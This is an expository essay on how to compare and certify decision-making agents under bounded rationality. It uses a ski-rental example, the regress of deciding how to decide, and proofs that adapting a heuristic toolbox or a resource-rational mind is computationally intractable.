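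A proven upper bound can show which agent leads even when the optimum is unknown. Suppose 100 is known to be the optimum on the first task, the best known result on the second is 50, and someone proves that no solution to the second can exceed 70. B leads whenever the second task's optimum is below 75, so B leads here. If the proven bound were 120, either agent could be ahead, and the evaluator could at least report that the order is undecided. Dividing results by the bound would keep the scores stable when someone finds a better solution, but they would still change when someone proves a tighter bound. Lowering the bound from 120 to 70, for example, would move the lead from A to B.

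Pairwise comparison needs no reference score. The evaluator counts the tasks on which each agent beats the other. Here each agent wins one task, and the result would remain a tie even if someone later found a better solution. This method ignores how much an agent wins by, and with more than two agents it may not produce a ranking. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. An evaluator who preferred the winner of each pair would have circular preferences, like the car buyer.

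The evaluator could instead multiply the ratios and take the square root for two tasks, the cube root for three and so on. B then leads by 0.73 to 0.69 with the old references and by 0.52 to 0.49 with the new ones. A new reference changes both agents' scores by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order. But an agent that gets zero on one task gets zero overall. In *FrontierOR*, even Claude Fable 5 returned no valid solution for 31 percent of the large cases, so all twelve models would tie at zero.

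## The same agents under every standard

Changing the reference score or the standard can reverse the ranking of two agents, even on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Take the skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. Agent R always rents, agent K rents until it buys on day 10, and agent T rents until it buys on day 5. Season one lasts 4 days with probability 0.9 and 12 days otherwise. Season two lasts 4 days with probability 0.9 and 30 days otherwise.

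### Three skiers, two seasons

In a 4-day season, all three agents rent throughout and pay 4. In a long season, K pays 9 + 10 = 19, T pays 4 + 10 = 14, and R pays 12 or 30. T's expected cost over the two possible seasons is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5.0. Regret is the agent's cost minus what someone who knew the season's length in advance would pay, and lower numbers are better.

| Standard | What the evaluator has to know | R | K | T |
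|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, season one | Possible lengths and their odds | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Expected cost, season two | Possible lengths and their odds | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| The same, if T pays c to learn the odds | Lengths, odds and c | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 + c |
| Worst ratio, 4 or 12 days | Possible lengths | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Worst ratio, 4 or 30 days | Possible lengths | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
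| Worst ratio, any length | Only the prices | No limit | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Worst regret, any length | Only the prices | No limit | 9 | 9 |
| Coherence | The agent's own choices | Passes | Passes | Passes |

R has the lowest expected cost in season one and T has the lowest in season two. They pay the same in a short season, so which of them has the lower expected cost depends only on the length of the long season, and it switches at 14 days. By the ecological standard, R suits season one and T suits season two. An evaluator who used R's score as the reference would find T slightly worse in season one and much better in season two.

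K never has the lowest expected cost, but it has the best competitive ratio if the season can have any length. T's ratio of 2.8 comes from a season of exactly five days, when it pays 14 instead of 5. Neither of the two possible seasons lasts five days, so an evaluator who knows the possible lengths, but not their odds, can ignore that case. T then beats K in both seasons. K's better ratio is therefore useful only if the list of possible lengths might be wrong.

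K and T have the same worst regret because T can lose 9 in a five-day season and K can lose 9 in any season of ten days or more. Their ratios differ because 9 adds proportionally more to a bill of 5 than to a bill of 10. Worst regret also doesn't distinguish them from an agent that buys on the first morning, which pays 10 instead of 1 if the season ends that evening.

Ranking the agents by regret over many seasons gives another order. After 100 repetitions of season one, T's expected regret against the best fixed rule is 20 and K's is 70. After 100 repetitions of season two, T's is zero, K's is 50 and R's is 160. None of the three learns, so each agent's total grows in proportion to the number of repetitions.

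Coherence doesn't distinguish between the agents. Even K's choice minimises expected cost for someone who gives a 95 percent chance to a nine-day season and a 5 percent chance to a 100-day one. An evaluator could show that K had contradicted itself only if K had also stated the odds of season two and said it wanted the lowest expected cost.

Under resource rationality, if T has to learn the odds of season two itself, it beats K only when c is below 0.5. But "buy on day 5" is as easy to follow as "buy on day 10", so c applies to finding the rule, not to using it. If someone else has already found the rule, c is zero for T. Whether resource rationality avoids the intractability of the ideal depends on how hard that earlier search was.

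### Whether limits make the problem harder

Gigerenzer mainly objects that resource rationality makes the agent's problem harder. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) consider a used-car buyer who is supposed to stop looking once the drawbacks of searching further outweigh the benefits. To find that point, the buyer would have to foresee what else they would find, what it would cost to keep looking and what else they could do with the time. They conclude that this can demand more of the buyer than full rationality does. The skier has the same difficulty. Learning the odds of season two is worth 0.5 compared with using K's rule, but the skier must already know the odds to calculate that.

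Gigerenzer and two co-authors later wrote that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". This is too strong as a general law, since a shop that may use only three suppliers has an easier choice than one that may use 300. But it is often true of limits on thinking. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three problems of deciding how to deliberate are computationally hard, including how to divide thinking time among several tasks and how to divide it among the actions the agent is choosing between.

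### Deciding how to decide

An agent that tries to deliberate optimally also has to decide how to choose its way of deliberating. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, uses the example of saving for retirement. The saver first has to decide how much to save this year. Working that out takes effort, so the saver also has to choose a method for doing it. Choosing a method takes effort too, so the saver has to decide how to choose one, and so on without end.

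Penalising an agent for computation doesn't stop the regress. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) starts by subtracting from each policy's utility a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate that policy. The agent then has to evaluate the reduced utilities, which takes more computation and so requires another penalty. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's conclusion that an agent cannot optimise the procedure it uses to optimise.

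In daily life people stop deciding how to decide at some point, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, sees the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, instead continues the regress beyond every finite level. In this model, the agent's options include every way of refining its view of its options, and it takes the one that looks best. Lipman concludes that economists can consistently assume a limited agent uses an "optimal" procedure.

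That answers a charge of inconsistency, but an agent couldn't act on it. Thorstad objects that the higher the level of deliberation, the less the problem resembles any that a limited agent faces. The more practical answer in *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) is to accept that the highest level of deliberation may not be optimal.

Thorstad would also judge the levels separately. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Relying on quick reasoning may be a sensible policy, because checking everything takes too long, but here both the reasoning and the answer are wrong. Someone who judged the answer only by the policy behind it would have to call it rational.

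Separate verdicts are useful for grading agents too. Suppose a skier pays 0.6 to learn the odds of season two and then buys on day 5. The total expected cost is 5.6, more than K's 5.5. The skier chose the right day but paid too much for the information, and a single score of 5.6 does not show which of the two choices was wrong.

### Whether evolution or training can find the rule

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer look for the best program in advance. Lieder and Griffiths similarly say that people get good heuristics from evolution and learning, though they allow that a mind may also need heuristics for choosing among its heuristics. Both answers spare the agent the hard problem by leaving it to the designer or to evolution and learning. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that research on how to reason usually describes the best solution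 and neglects the process that would find it.

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, examined that process of adaptation for the adaptive toolbox, the collection of simple heuristics that Gigerenzer's school attributes to the human mind. Researchers had widely assumed that the theory avoids intractability because every heuristic in the toolbox is fast. Otworowska and colleagues argue that adapting the toolbox is itself intractable.

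In the formal version of the problem, a situation is a list of yes-or-no facts, and only some actions are satisfactory in it. A heuristic is a checklist of these facts. If the first fact is true, the agent takes a certain action, and if not, it checks the next one. If none is true, it takes a default action. Another checklist, the selector, picks which heuristic to use. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size whose ecological rationality reaches a given threshold.

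Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, calculate that with 40 facts and 10 actions there are more possible toolboxes than elementary particles in the universe. That number alone doesn't make the search hard, because sixty names can also be ordered in more ways than there are particles, and a computer can still alphabetize them instantly.

The proof works by reduction, which means translating a problem that is already known to be hard into the new one. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, has a version with a network of seven points, which one can picture as villages. The known problem, called Dominating Set, is whether a given number of depots is enough for every village to have a depot or be next to one. Here three are enough, in villages 2, 6 and 7:

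| Village | The village and its neighbours | Depot that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 4, 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1, 5, 7 | 7 |

In the translation, each village becomes a situation, a fact and an action. In the situation for village 1, facts 1, 3 and 7 are true, and actions 1, 3 and 7 are satisfactory. The other rows work the same way. The task is then to find a single heuristic that uses at most three actions and never fails. One such heuristic is to take action 2 if fact 2 is true, otherwise action 6 if fact 6 is true, and otherwise action 7.

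It works because the three depots serve every village. Conversely, a heuristic succeeds in a village's situation only if it picks that village or one of its neighbours, so the three actions of any heuristic that never fails are places where depots would serve every village. A fast method for finding toolboxes would therefore also place depots quickly. Dominating Set is NP-hard, so no such method exists unless P equals NP.

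Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, proved the same for resource-rational minds. The task is to find a design whose decisions reach a given average quality and whose resource use stays below a given limit. They translated a different hard problem, Exact Cover by 3-Sets, into this task. A manager faces that problem when dividing the whole staff into trios chosen from a list of trios who work well together.

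They also proved that a mind that maximises expected utility is easy to find. A short program can try every action and take the best one, although running it may take far too long. The program that measures every delivery route is an example, and it is only a few lines long. A simple heuristic runs quickly, but finding the right one may take too long.

### How much the proofs rule out

Both proofs assume that P doesn't equal NP. They don't depend on the stronger claim in a Radboud University announcement, *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?*, that the time needed to solve any NP-hard problem grows exponentially. The new algorithms for 3-SAT have since disproved that claim, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

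The proofs also concern methods that must succeed in every possible environment. In their 2019 paper, Rich and colleagues tested several assumptions that might make the search easier. It doesn't help to guarantee that a good toolbox exists, or to start with a good toolbox and change the environment one small step at a time. If a fast method could always repair the toolbox after a small change, one could solve the original problem quickly by building any environment in small steps and repairing the toolbox after each one.

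Rich and colleagues also argue against the reply that evolution was lucky. Luck poorly explains a toolbox that has to keep working as the world changes, they say, just as it poorly explains a coin that lands tails 100 times in a row. The proof also applies to random search, if one accepts a further conjecture that most complexity theorists believe.

They also say that the problem remains hard for any threshold above zero, so settling for "good enough" doesn't help. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because this version of the proof doesn't rule out a fast method for finding toolboxes that are nearly as good as the best. To set the threshold at 50 percent, Sweers adds seven dummy situations, each with one satisfactory action that works nowhere else. No heuristic with three actions can then succeed in more than seven of the 14 situations, so only the best possible result meets the threshold,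 and a heuristic that succeeds in six situations fails.

For some heuristics, though, even getting close to the best is hard. Sweers cites a 2006 result by Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon that no fast method can reliably find the best order of cues for take-the-best, or even one sufficiently close to it.

Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Heuristic Decision Making*, had already replied that finding the best order is a problem for modellers, not for consumers, who get their order another way. Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, which requires only counting and often gives a good order. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people can find useful rules, but it gives up any claim that those rules are close to the best.

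Real environments may also be easier than the worst ones. Sweers found restrictions on the environment under which a fast method can find a good toolbox. Small problems are easy in any case. With five facts and ten actions, there are only about 56 million toolboxes, and a computer could try them all. On the map of seven villages, repeatedly choosing a village that serves the most villages still without a depot gives a perfect answer, such as 3, 5 and 6. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way like this, but say that this isn't yet an explanation.

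Lieder and Griffiths say that adaptation needs strong enough pressure for long enough, or enough relevant experience, and that it may not settle on the best rule when many do about equally well. The toolbox proof applies to any process of adaptation, including the training of an AI agent. Long training may produce a very good policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is nearly the best one possible.

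### Comparing agents and certifying them

An evaluator usually starts with agents that somebody else has built. Sweers proved that using a given toolbox is fast, with a number of steps that grows roughly as the square of the number of facts. To estimate how often the toolbox succeeds, the evaluator can run it on a random sample of situations. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 situations are enough to be 95 percent confident that the measured success rate is within 5 percentage points of the true one. This holds whether there are a thousand possible situations or a trillion, provided the evaluator can recognise a satisfactory action.

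Comparing K and T is similarly easy. Their expected costs in season two differ by 0.5. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 468 seasons per agent if each skis in its own randomly drawn seasons, but after only about 36 if both ski in the same seasons. Fewer are needed because the agents pay the same in every short season, so the evaluator no longer mistakes luck with the weather for a difference in skill. Neither calculation requires knowing the best rule.

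To claim that T is the best possible agent for season two, the evaluator has to show that no other rule does better. Buying in the first four days costs at least 10, since every season lasts at least four days. Each day of waiting past day 5 adds 0.1 to the expected cost, and never buying costs 6.6 on average. So no rule costs less than 5.0 on average.

When there are too many rules to search, the evaluator can use a lower bound on cost instead. Someone who knew each season's length in advance would pay 4 in a short season and 10 in a long one, or 4.6 on average. No agent can average less, so T's cost is at most 9 percent above the best possible and K's is at most 20 percent above it. The evaluator can certify both figures without knowing that T is the best or that K is only 10 percent worse than T.

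A simple bound also shows that two depots can't be enough, so there is no need to check all 21 pairs. Village 2 needs a depot in 2 or 3, village 6 needs one in 4 or 6, and village 7 needs one in 1, 5 or 7. No village appears in more than one of these lists, so these three villages need three different depots.

Such an argument sometimes gives too low a number. Four villages on a ring road need two depots, because one depot serves only its own village and the two next to it. But any two of the four could share a depot, so the same argument proves only that they need at least one. Better arguments exist here, but nobody knows a quick way to find a tight bound for every map.

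An evaluator may have no useful bound for the shop's agent. If the agent earns $50 a day and none of 100 rivals earns more, it is the best of those tested, but the best possible agent might earn $51 or $500.
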